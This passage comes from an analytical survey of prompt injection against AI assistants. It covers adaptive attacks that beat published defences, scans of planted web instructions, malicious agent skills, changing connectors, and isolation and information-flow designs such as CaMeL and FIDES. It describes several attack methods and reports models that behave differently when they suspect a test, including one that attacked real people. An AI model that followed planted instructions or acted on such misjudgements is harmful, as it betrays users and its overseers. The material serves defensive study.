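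A filter can also examine the assistant's actions. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model between the assistant and its tools to check each call before it runs. The guard has more evidence than an email filter, since a harmless-sounding message may lead to an obviously suspicious payment. It still relies on a model's judgement, whereas some system designs impose fixed restrictions on actions.

*StepGuard* was tested partly on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of the outside text in these tasks contains instructions that the assistant should follow, just as a coding assistant has to follow the setup guide of a project it installs. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would score very well on a test containing only malicious instructions, but fail at tasks like these.

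### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

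In each automated attack, a program generated several versions of the planted text, ran them against the defended model and scored how close each came to the goal. It then revised the best versions and repeated the process. Depending on the experiment, the researchers made the revisions with a language model, reinforcement learning, or calculations that require access to the defended model's internals. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

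Each family of defences failed. On *AgentDojo*, the automated search beat both Spotlighting and the repeated user request more than 95 percent of the time. It succeeded 96 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to prefer the user's instruction over a planted one. Three of four detection filters let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. A few of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so not all the results concern planted instructions.

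MELON, a defence against planted instructions, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request hidden. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON blocks it. The search beat MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacking model had no explanation of how it worked, and 95 percent of the time once the researchers had provided one. MELON relies on planted instructions having the same effect with or without the user's request, and an attacker who knows this can write one whose effect depends on the request.

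These percentages are success rates for a whole search, which may take hundreds of tries, so they don't mean that a single email has a 95 percent chance of working. Someone attacking a stranger's mailbox also gets no score after each failure, but they can buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it, as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did with an imitation agent. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that falls between these two situations. Its automated attackers get feedback while they develop an injection, but the finished text then has to extract private information from unseen conversations.

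#### The public contest and its reuse

The largest public test since then was a March 2026 contest that Gray Swan designed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Contestants had to make an agent carry out a harmful action without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, an average of nearly 600 per person, and that every model failed at least some of the time.

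Users can often stop an attack they see, so this contest, which requires concealment, is a better guide to data theft than a test that counts any forbidden action. But the benchmark Gray Swan later builds from the contest reuses its attacks without adapting them to new models. The 1,810 attacks used on Astra date from April or earlier, and OpenAI released the model in September. Astra's 8.5 percent therefore measures how well attacks developed against older models transfer to a new one. A contestant who could work on Astra directly might succeed more often.

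Anthropic has published some results from live attackers. In May, VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09 percent with safeguards on. Professional attackers also worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser agent was 31 percent before safeguards. Two months later, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is a striking change. Even so, if the trials were independent, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

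Statistical analysis can't correct for attacks that a test leaves out. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Auto Mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. His web page didn't contain harmful instructions, but it led the model through steps that looked sensible and ended with the model running the attacker's code. Both results can be right, because the firm's test didn't include Rehberger's attack.

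### What benchmarks miss

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a test environment, not the chance that a user will lose data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures. In practice, an attacker must also get the assistant to retrieve the planted text and then get the data out, which lowers the risk. The risk depends just as much on how often anyone attacks, which no benchmark measures.

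Most benchmark runs end when the task does, so they miss attacks that take effect later. If an assistant saves a false address on Monday and uses it on Thursday, a test that ends on Monday counts the attack as failed. Both Torres et al. and Zhang et al. therefore had to build separate experiments for stored memory.

Benchmarks such as *AgentDojo* also assume that the apps are honest. The benchmark developers write the tools and descriptions, and the attacker controls only some of the data. A good score on planted emails is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an app built by an attacker and listed in a real store. These tests can also miss false statements, such as the merchants' lies to shopping agents.

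The model may also detect that it is being tested. Simulated mailboxes tend to be small and tidy, and a model that recognises one might act more cautiously than it would with a real user's mail. OpenAI lists test awareness among the limits of its alignment tests for Astra.

Suspecting a test can also make a model more reckless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its assigned task. No planted instruction was involved. In recreations of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues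 recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was real. Following this recommendation can't correct an attack success rate that is low because the model suspected a test and behaved well.

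## Surveys of app stores and attacks found in use

Researchers have to study how often people attack real assistants by looking where attackers might leave traces, such as app stores, public web pages and criminal forums. Benchmarks cannot measure the frequency of these attacks. Most of the research dates from 2026, and much of it counts apps that an attacker could use rather than actual attacks.

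### The ChatGPT app store

Wang and colleagues, whose test app redirected a hotel search to Osaka, also surveyed ChatGPT's app store. On May 4, 2026, they downloaded the listing of every app in OpenAI's public directory, and the code of the apps' panels where they could get it. The directory had grown from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888, with 369 added in March alone.

They wanted to know whether OpenAI could protect users by withdrawing the function that lets an app post messages into the shared context. Seventy-five apps, or 8.4 percent, used it. The samples they checked by hand were harmless. A language app, for instance, used it to prompt the model to write a review sentence after each vocabulary quiz. Withdrawing the function would remove a feature from those 75 apps, but many more could misuse it, since any connected app can call it.

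Wang and colleagues found no outside developer's app using the undocumented settings that raise a message's priority or hide it from the user. OpenAI could therefore probably disable these settings without breaking anything in the store. The result is weaker evidence that nobody abuses them, because the program used in the survey could read only 969 of the 1,301 panels and can miss calls that an app makes indirectly. Apps can also load more code after a panel opens, as a developer hiding abuse would do.

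Store reviewers face the same difficulty. If an app posts a fixed sentence, a reviewer can read it in the code. But some apps assemble the message while running, often from whatever the developer's server has just returned, so the reviewer can see that the app will post something but not what. During the review, the server might return a request to summarise the results above, then a month later return a planted instruction, without any change to the approved code. To catch this, OpenAI would have to check messages as apps post them, and the check would need to judge free text, with all the weaknesses of a filter.

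### Apps that change after users connect them

A July 2026 report by Antipov had a headline saying that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their access rights within six weeks. The figure comes from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. The company tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them, or 37 percent, had at least one change to their tools, descriptions, inputs, permissions or instructions.

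Few of those changes involved formal permissions. Connectors asked for 86 new permissions in all, so at most about 3 percent of connectors asked for more access. The actual share was lower, because Slack's connector alone went from one permission to 34. Developers far more often added tools (1,686 of them) or rewrote tool descriptions (1,127). New tools can matter as much as new permissions. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, including four that can delete or overwrite material, and 21 previously read-only connectors gained the ability to make changes.

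The 37 percent figure may understate the six-week rate. The two directories together listed about 1,440 connectors in early May and 2,470 at the end of June, so PromptArmor must have watched many of its 2,517 connectors for only part of the period. The company doesn't explain how often it checked each one. It sells connector monitoring, which gives it a reason to make the changes sound alarming, but it doesn't claim that any of them was malicious.

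Asking users for approval again whenever a tool's definition changes is a problematic way to stop rug pulls, because so many honest developers change their apps. A user with ten typical connectors would have seen about four of them change in those six weeks, some more than once. People who approve many harmless updates are unlikely to read a harmful one closely.

During this period, ChatGPT also added a field that lets connectors write instructions directly into the model's context. By the end of June, 283 connectors used it. One of them, Aleph, instructs the model to send Aleph a report whenever a tool gives a poor result. PromptArmor points out that the report could include sensitive data the user was working on. Aleph's developers presumably just want feedback, but the effect is similar to Wu and colleagues' travel app, whose description led the model to pass on a medical history.

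PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service to answer requests. Claude's benchmark scores don't measure how well that service's model resists planted instructions.

### Faulty servers and malicious skills

Surveys of MCP servers mostly find carelessness. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests of servers that anyone on the internet could reach in July. The researchers confirmed 640 working servers, audited 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities. Almost 92 percent of the audited servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to check that a user has authorised a request. The servers are also hard to track, since 41.6 percent of the 640 disappeared within three days.

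Broader surveys have found lower rates of known flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries in six registries, or 1.2 percent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool-poisoning problems in 5.5 percent. An attacker could exploit these flaws, but they don't show that the developers meant any harm. The possible damage is growing, however. Tools that act on the outside world rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

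The clearest evidence of deliberately malicious entries comes from stores for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that a coding agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. The scripts run on the user's computer with the user's privileges. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January. They searched the text and code for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment containing fake login keys and monitored whether it tried to send the keys out, contact undeclared sites or gain extra privileges. This monitoring flagged 762 skills, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious.

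The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16 percent of the collection. An earlier study had flagged 26.1 percent of skills as potentially risky without testing whether they were malicious, so the headline figure changes more than a hundredfold depending on whether a study counts "risky" or "malicious" skills. The count of 157 is a minimum because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and a skill that waited more than a minute before acting would not have acted before the test ended. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

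Other surveys have found rates above and below this. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries, some of which advertise security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 hidden malicious skills from a scan of 134,934, though people reviewed only a sample of what the detector flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 on a single store, ClawHub, but the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

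A few attackers are responsible for many of the malicious skills found. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1 percent of their malicious skills to one actor who imitated well-known brands. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources for *MalSkillBench*, and 81 percent came from two accounts. Most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. A store's count of malicious skills can therefore rise or fall sharply when one attacker arrives or leaves.

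Guo and colleagues also report that prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 skills, but this finding depends on how they define the term. In 86.3 percent of the skills, the attacker lists malware with a trustworthy-sounding name as a prerequisite, which the agent is supposed to install. Guo and colleagues count this as impersonating a dependency. Yet their example of prompt injection elsewhere in the paper is a skill whose written instructions tell the agent to download and run just such a program. Under a broader definition, most of these attacks do rely on an agent obeying planted text, although ordinary malware then carries out the theft.

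### Planted instructions on public web pages

An attacker has to write a malicious skill for agents and put it where they will find it. Text on a web page is harder to interpret, because its author may be a thief, a prankster or a site owner who dislikes AI. The text may also stay online for years without an assistant ever reading it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed scan so far. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so they grouped matches that shared the same features, reviewed them, and kept only text meant to instruct a model. That left 9,676 pages on 285 sites, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results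 from two search services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

Very few of these were attempts at theft. The largest group, with 8,469 instructions, told the model to produce meaningless output, such as a string of random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. A further 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, site or person. Only 13 were meant to obtain confidential information, and nine of those asked only for the model's standing instructions. In the Common Crawl data, site owners had placed about 81 percent of the instructions themselves. Much of this activity is therefore a dispute between websites and the companies that scrape them.

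The instructions were not very effective either. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing them. Smaller models followed them up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, which helps a model identify where a passage comes from, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

Searching for stock phrases mostly finds crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the instructions they found tried to override the model's task, but most of their search terms were phrases for doing that. Their search would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which never mentioned an AI and read like staff guidance. Models have also learned to resist the best-known phrases, which may partly explain the low success rate.

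Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It looked for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, advertising, instructions to keep AI away and a page that lured agents into loading endless text. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, but they were simple, and the example Google shows was a site owner's experiment. Others told an assistant to delete the user's files. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown.

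A report by the security company Forcepoint describes instructions to make payments, which Google's account from the same week does not mention. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports but attributes their findings separately. Forcepoint found ten planted texts on live sites, with aims including financial fraud and the theft of login keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In that article, a Forcepoint researcher noted that the damage depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that can only summarise is low-risk.

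Two other companies have found similar text. In March, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, described pages that tried to make an agent start a transaction or send its user to a fraudulent payment link. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler had found hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. Agents have made such payments in laboratory tests, but finding the text does not show that any user's agent has paid. Unit 42 ranks malicious pages by the attacker's intent because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeed.

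One of Unit 42's cases came from a working scam, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told any AI reviewing adverts that a compliance team had already approved the page. Unit 42 reported this in December 2025 as the first case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against an advert checker in use.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Legitimate businesses are also trying to influence assistants. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

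The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, as the reader expects, but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated chat. Website owners don't need any expertise, since free software adds the buttons. The software's promoters describe the technique as a way to get more mentions from AI.

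As with SearchLeak, the assistant receives the planted text as though the user had typed it. It could help prevent the attack by showing the whole prompt and waiting for the user to send it, or by asking before it saves the memory.

Microsoft has strong evidence of intent, because the prompts are readable in the links, but weaker evidence of effect. The company reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot. It doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the recommendation. Its example of an executive who commits millions to a vendor on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. A real victim would probably never know, because a biased recommendation looks like any other.

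### Criminal tools and a state-aligned group

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The story drew on *Notes from Underground*, published in July by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Proofpoint's researchers watched closed criminal forums and found subscriptions, starting at about $150 a month, to software that produces emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions.

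The products copy methods that researchers had already published. One hides white text on an email's white background. Another creates an invitation that the victim's calendar adds automatically, as in the attack on Gemini. The invitation contains an instruction for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. The quality of the products is uneven. In one sample PDF, the instruction is in a part of the file that an assistant may never read. Sellers also discussed planting text in online adverts, so that it would load on sites the attacker doesn't control.

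Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and says it had not seen criminals use the hidden-text technique regularly or at scale. It suggests that criminals have little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well. An advertised subscription does not prove that anyone has bought one or that the tool works.

At least one group has used planted text in a real operation, though to hide malware from defenders rather than to steal data through an AI assistant. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported in September that the group had put a request about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The request would presumably make a model refuse to read further.

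### How far each case got

The evidence in these cases falls into three grades. In the first, investigators found planted text, but nothing shows that anyone aimed it at a particular target or that an assistant read it. In the second, someone used planted text in a real operation. The third, a confirmed loss, would require an identifiable victim who lost data or money because a model followed the planted instructions.

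| Case | Reported by | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions across the public web | Khodayari and colleagues; Google | Text found |
| Payment instructions on web pages | Unit 42; Infosecurity Magazine; Mascellino | Text found |
| Attack generators for sale | Proofpoint | Text found |
| Scam page aimed at advert checkers | Unit 42 | Attack attempted |
| Malicious skills in public stores | Liu and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | Attack attempted |
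| Recommendations planted in memory | Microsoft | Attack attempted |
| Malware that disrupts AI analysis | The Hacker News | Attack attempted |

None of them reaches the third grade. Liu and colleagues come closest, citing the espionage campaign GTG-1002 as a case in which attackers installed a backdoor through an innocent-looking skill. But Anthropic, which exposed that campaign in November 2025, described attackers who were operating Claude Code themselves, which is misuse of an assistant by its own user rather than an attack on the user. The cryptocurrency campaign in the skill stores may well have had victims, but Guo and colleagues studied the skills, not the people who installed them.

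### Rare, or unseen?

Losses may be rare because attacks are rare. The scans support this, since they found millions of clean pages for every handful with planted text, and almost none of that text was meant to steal data. Proofpoint also gives a plausible explanation, that a criminal who can already fool employees with a fake login page gains little from an attack that depends on which assistant the victim uses, what it retrieves and whether its model follows the planted instructions. When Microsoft and Google fixed the flaws that researchers had shown them, neither company reported any sign that criminals had used those flaws.

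But the scans covered public material, which is the easiest to search. The most damaging demonstrations used private emails, support tickets and shared documents, which such scans miss. A theft may also leave no trace the victim can see, as with ShadowLeak. Even a company that discovers a leaked password may be unable to tell whether it leaked through an assistant or a phishing email.

How much the silence proves depends on how often a theft would come to light. If each of N thefts has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance that none does is

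(1 − d)^N

If one theft in 100 becomes public, 300 thefts would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no public case. For 10,000 thefts to have the same chance, fewer than one in 3,000 could become public. Nobody knows the real share, but the absence of known victims is strong evidence against mass theft and only weak evidence against a few hundred careful attacks on chosen targets.

The value of d also depends on what the attacker takes. People notice when money leaves an account, and anyone can inspect a transfer on a public blockchain. If attackers were regularly using planted text to steal from wallets, somebody would probably have traced it by now. Data theft is harder to notice because the copied documents remain in place. Biased advice is too, because a shopper whom a merchant has steered to a more expensive pair of shoes still receives the shoes. The lack of reported losses is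 therefore stronger evidence against frequent payment attacks than against frequent data theft or biased advice.

Assistant vendors are in the best position to find attacks in use, because they hold records of what their models read and which tools the models then called. They could search those records for private data sent to an unfamiliar address just after the model had read a stranger's text, and publish how many cases they found and how they searched. A company's statement that it knows of no victims is much weaker evidence without a description of the search.

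## Trials of system designs that contain an injection

A vendor that cannot detect every attack can still limit the harm a successful one does. Several research groups have built assistants on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions. They measured how much harm those instructions could then do, and most also measured how much useful work the assistant could no longer do.

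### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

IsolateGPT, a system by Wu and colleagues, gives each app its own "spoke", which has a separate instance of a language model, a separate memory and a separate process on the computer. Spokes cannot contact each other directly, so every message between them passes through a trusted hub. The hub has a planning model, a memory of the user's chats, and an "operator", an ordinary program that forwards messages. The operator contains no language model, so an instruction planted in a message can't change what it does.

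The request to email John the annual report would go through these steps:

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the app descriptions. It picks the email app for the job and notes that the drive may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email app's spoke and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any personal data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which app will provide the file.
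4. The hub replies with the format that a request must follow. The email spoke fills it in, and the hub forwards it to the drive spoke if the user approves.
5. The drive spoke fetches the report, and its answer returns through the hub after another approval.
6. The user approves the email itself, because nobody can unsend it.

If the mailbox contains the outsider's planted instruction, the email spoke's model may well follow it. But the model can't open the drive; it can only request other files from the hub, and the user sees that request. The hub also compares each request with its initial plan and adds a warning if the request looks unexpected. In this example the comparison might not help, because the plan already includes the drive. The user would have to notice that the request was for the wrong files.

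Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an assistant that had the same features but no isolation, running both on GPT-4. They used 1,598 attacks, combining the *InjecAgent* cases with 544 new ones aimed at data in the assistant's memory. Without isolation, 20.2 percent of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning.

The evaluation assumes that users refuse every permission request that carries a warning. If they approved half of these requests, up to 3.8 percent of the attacks could succeed. Theft of one app's data through another app was the hardest kind of attack to contain. Without isolation, 33 to 36 percent of these attacks worked, depending on the type of data, while with isolation, 14 to 19 percent led to a permission request.

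Isolation had little effect on how many tasks the assistants completed. Both completed all the tasks that needed one app or several independent apps, and 95 percent of those in which apps had to cooperate. The tests were simple, though. In one, the assistant had to type a word using 26 apps that each typed a single letter.

IsolateGPT took less than 30 percent longer on 75.73 percent of the 103 test queries, but speed is harder to judge from this figure because 42 of the 103 used no app. Queries that needed cooperating apps took 49 seconds on average, up from 25, and those with ten or more apps took 127 seconds, up from 58. The experiment granted every permission automatically, so these times leave out the user's reading and clicking. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

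### What a permitted exchange lets through

Users can see fewer permission requests by letting two apps exchange messages for a session or permanently, but a planted instruction can then exploit that permission. If the email app is always allowed to request files from the drive, a malicious email can bring confidential documents into the email spoke without the user being asked again. Wu and colleagues therefore don't allow permanent approval for actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, so the user has one last chance to notice the theft.

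IsolateGPT doesn't try to stop attacks inside a single app, so that approval is also the only safeguard against a malicious email that makes the email app forward other emails.

A malicious app can also inject instructions through answers that pass between apps, because a model at the hub reads them. In Wu and colleagues' test, isolation stopped the malicious ride-hailing app Quick Ride from adding $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. *ACE* repeated the test with a Quick Ride that put its instruction in the answer it returned, and the hub's model reported an inflated fare for Metro Hail. In another test, a malicious answer claimed that all the fare apps were compromised, and the assistant stopped without showing any fare. A malicious app description also made the planner leave out Metro Hail. These are single demonstrations without success rates, but they show that running apps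 in separate processes doesn't help much if the hub's own model reads whatever the apps write.

### A rule about sources and readers

Three other designs, CaMeL, FIDES and ACE, follow the data instead of relying mainly on walls between apps. They differ in detail but share a rule:

- Each piece of data carries a label that records its source and who may read it.
- Untrusted data may not choose actions.
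- Data may go only to its permitted readers.

Ordinary software applies the rule, so the rule holds even when an injection has fooled the model. If a model judged the text instead, the check would give only a probability.

The labels have to survive when the assistant combines data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use set operations for this:

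readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a forecast. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, but anyone who could have written to either document might have influenced the summary. As an assistant reads more documents, its output therefore becomes less trusted and fewer people may receive it.

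### The cloud-drive request under the rule

When the user asks the assistant to email John the annual report, a planning model reads only that request and writes a plan to find the report, find John's address, and send the report there. The model never reads the mailbox, so an instruction planted there by an outsider can't add a step that fetches other files.

A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails to find John's address. The planted instruction may trick it into returning the attacker's address instead. That address carries a label showing that it came from an untrusted email. Before the report goes out, the software checks the labels and blocks the transfer, because untrusted data determined the recipient and the attacker isn't one of the report's permitted readers.

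Now suppose the real John emails the user, asking them to send the report to the company's new auditor, and includes her address. The user reads the email and tells the assistant to do what John asks. Everyone involved wants the report sent, but the software blocks it again because the address came from the text of an email and the auditor isn't on the report's list of readers.

If the system treats all email text as untrusted, the labels in this case are the same as in the attack, so a check that uses only labels cannot allow one and block the other. A more specific policy could trust text from John, since mail servers can often verify a sender, but then anyone who broke into John's account could also direct the assistant.

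The user can get past the refusal by typing the auditor's address. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that lets data go to a new reader if the action resulted from trusted input alone, because the user is then assumed to have intended it. This keeps the protection, but the user has to do part of the assistant's job.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the apps and stores their results as labelled variables. When the program needs something from messy text, such as a name in an email, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as another labelled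 variable. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program accepts any meeting proposed by email, a stranger's email can get a meeting accepted. That email can't make the assistant forward a file, because the program has no branch for that.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policy, by contrast, can allow the email tool in general but refuse a particular email because of the data in it.

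Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed in *AgentDojo*. Their own agent, Randori, runs in their labelled programming language with its checks always on. It completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two succeeded because the agent's plan had made exceptions that explicitly marked untrusted data as acceptable.

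Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak data when the software around it retries a run that a policy blocked. Whether a run is blocked can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who could keep the retries going would need about 20 bits to learn a six-digit login code. The labels CaMeL uses to track data don't prevent this, because the retries are handled outside the interpreter that tracks the labels.

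CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to happen, so a long task may run for some time, use up model calls and change things before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before anything runs. It maps every path that execution could take, and a model checker, which searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. In one example, the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. Under a rule against messaging untrusted recipients, the checker can reject this plan before the assistant has read the channel. The privileged model then receives a description of the bad path and tries to write a better plan.

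The extension can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring human approval before a computer is disconnected from the network. It deliberately models loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. CaMeL's own checks are still needed because some labels become known only when the program runs.

### FIDES: hiding text until the assistant needs it

Some requests are hard to turn into a complete program in advance. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does. When an app returns data less trusted than what the model has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another app without reading its contents.

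Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text says. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and gives the planner only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. A malicious email can put a false meeting on the calendar, but it can influence the planner's next step only through the yes-or-no answer.

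Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in *AgentDojo*, mostly with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. *AgentDojo*'s automatic scoring counted a few more, which the researchers judged to be mistakes or actions that the policy permitted. The security therefore came from the checks, and FIDES hides text so that the assistant can finish more tasks while they are on.

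| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary assistant, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary assistant under the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt it would probably look instead at the drop in task completion from 84 percent with no checks to 50 percent with FIDES. A better model narrows that gap. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant under checks grew to 16 points because o1 handled the variables more competently. Current models would probably do better than o1.

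Better models can't recover all the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. The rule is designed to block these requests, which have the same form as John's request about the auditor. About 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the assistant reads, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks, so the share of tasks lost to the rule depends heavily on what people use an assistant for.

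The perfect security score is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to decide which fields a stranger can write to. If it wrongly marked one as trusted, the checks would let planted text in that field through.

By design, FIDES does not block all harm. A planted instruction can still make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, which the assistant then sends to the right person. An observer may also learn something from which tools the assistant calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this indirect leak because blocking such leaks would rule out most useful work. They note that the extra model calls add delay and use more tokens, but they don't measure how much.

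A more practical gap is that the tested version of FIDES checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak chains sent data out through an image in the reply, which the browser loaded without any tool call. Costa and colleagues say that the checks can also cover replies, and an assistant that displays external images would need them to.

### ACE: planning without seeing the apps

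FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) treats them as trusted information in defining CaMeL's guarantees. This assumption is reasonable when the injection arrives in a stranger's email, but it fails when a malicious app puts the injection in its own tool description, as in tool poisoning.

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, treats app descriptions as possibly malicious too. Its planner receives only the user's request, not a list of installed apps. For a request to summarise a document, it writes a short program that uses two imaginary apps, one that loads documents and one that summarises text.

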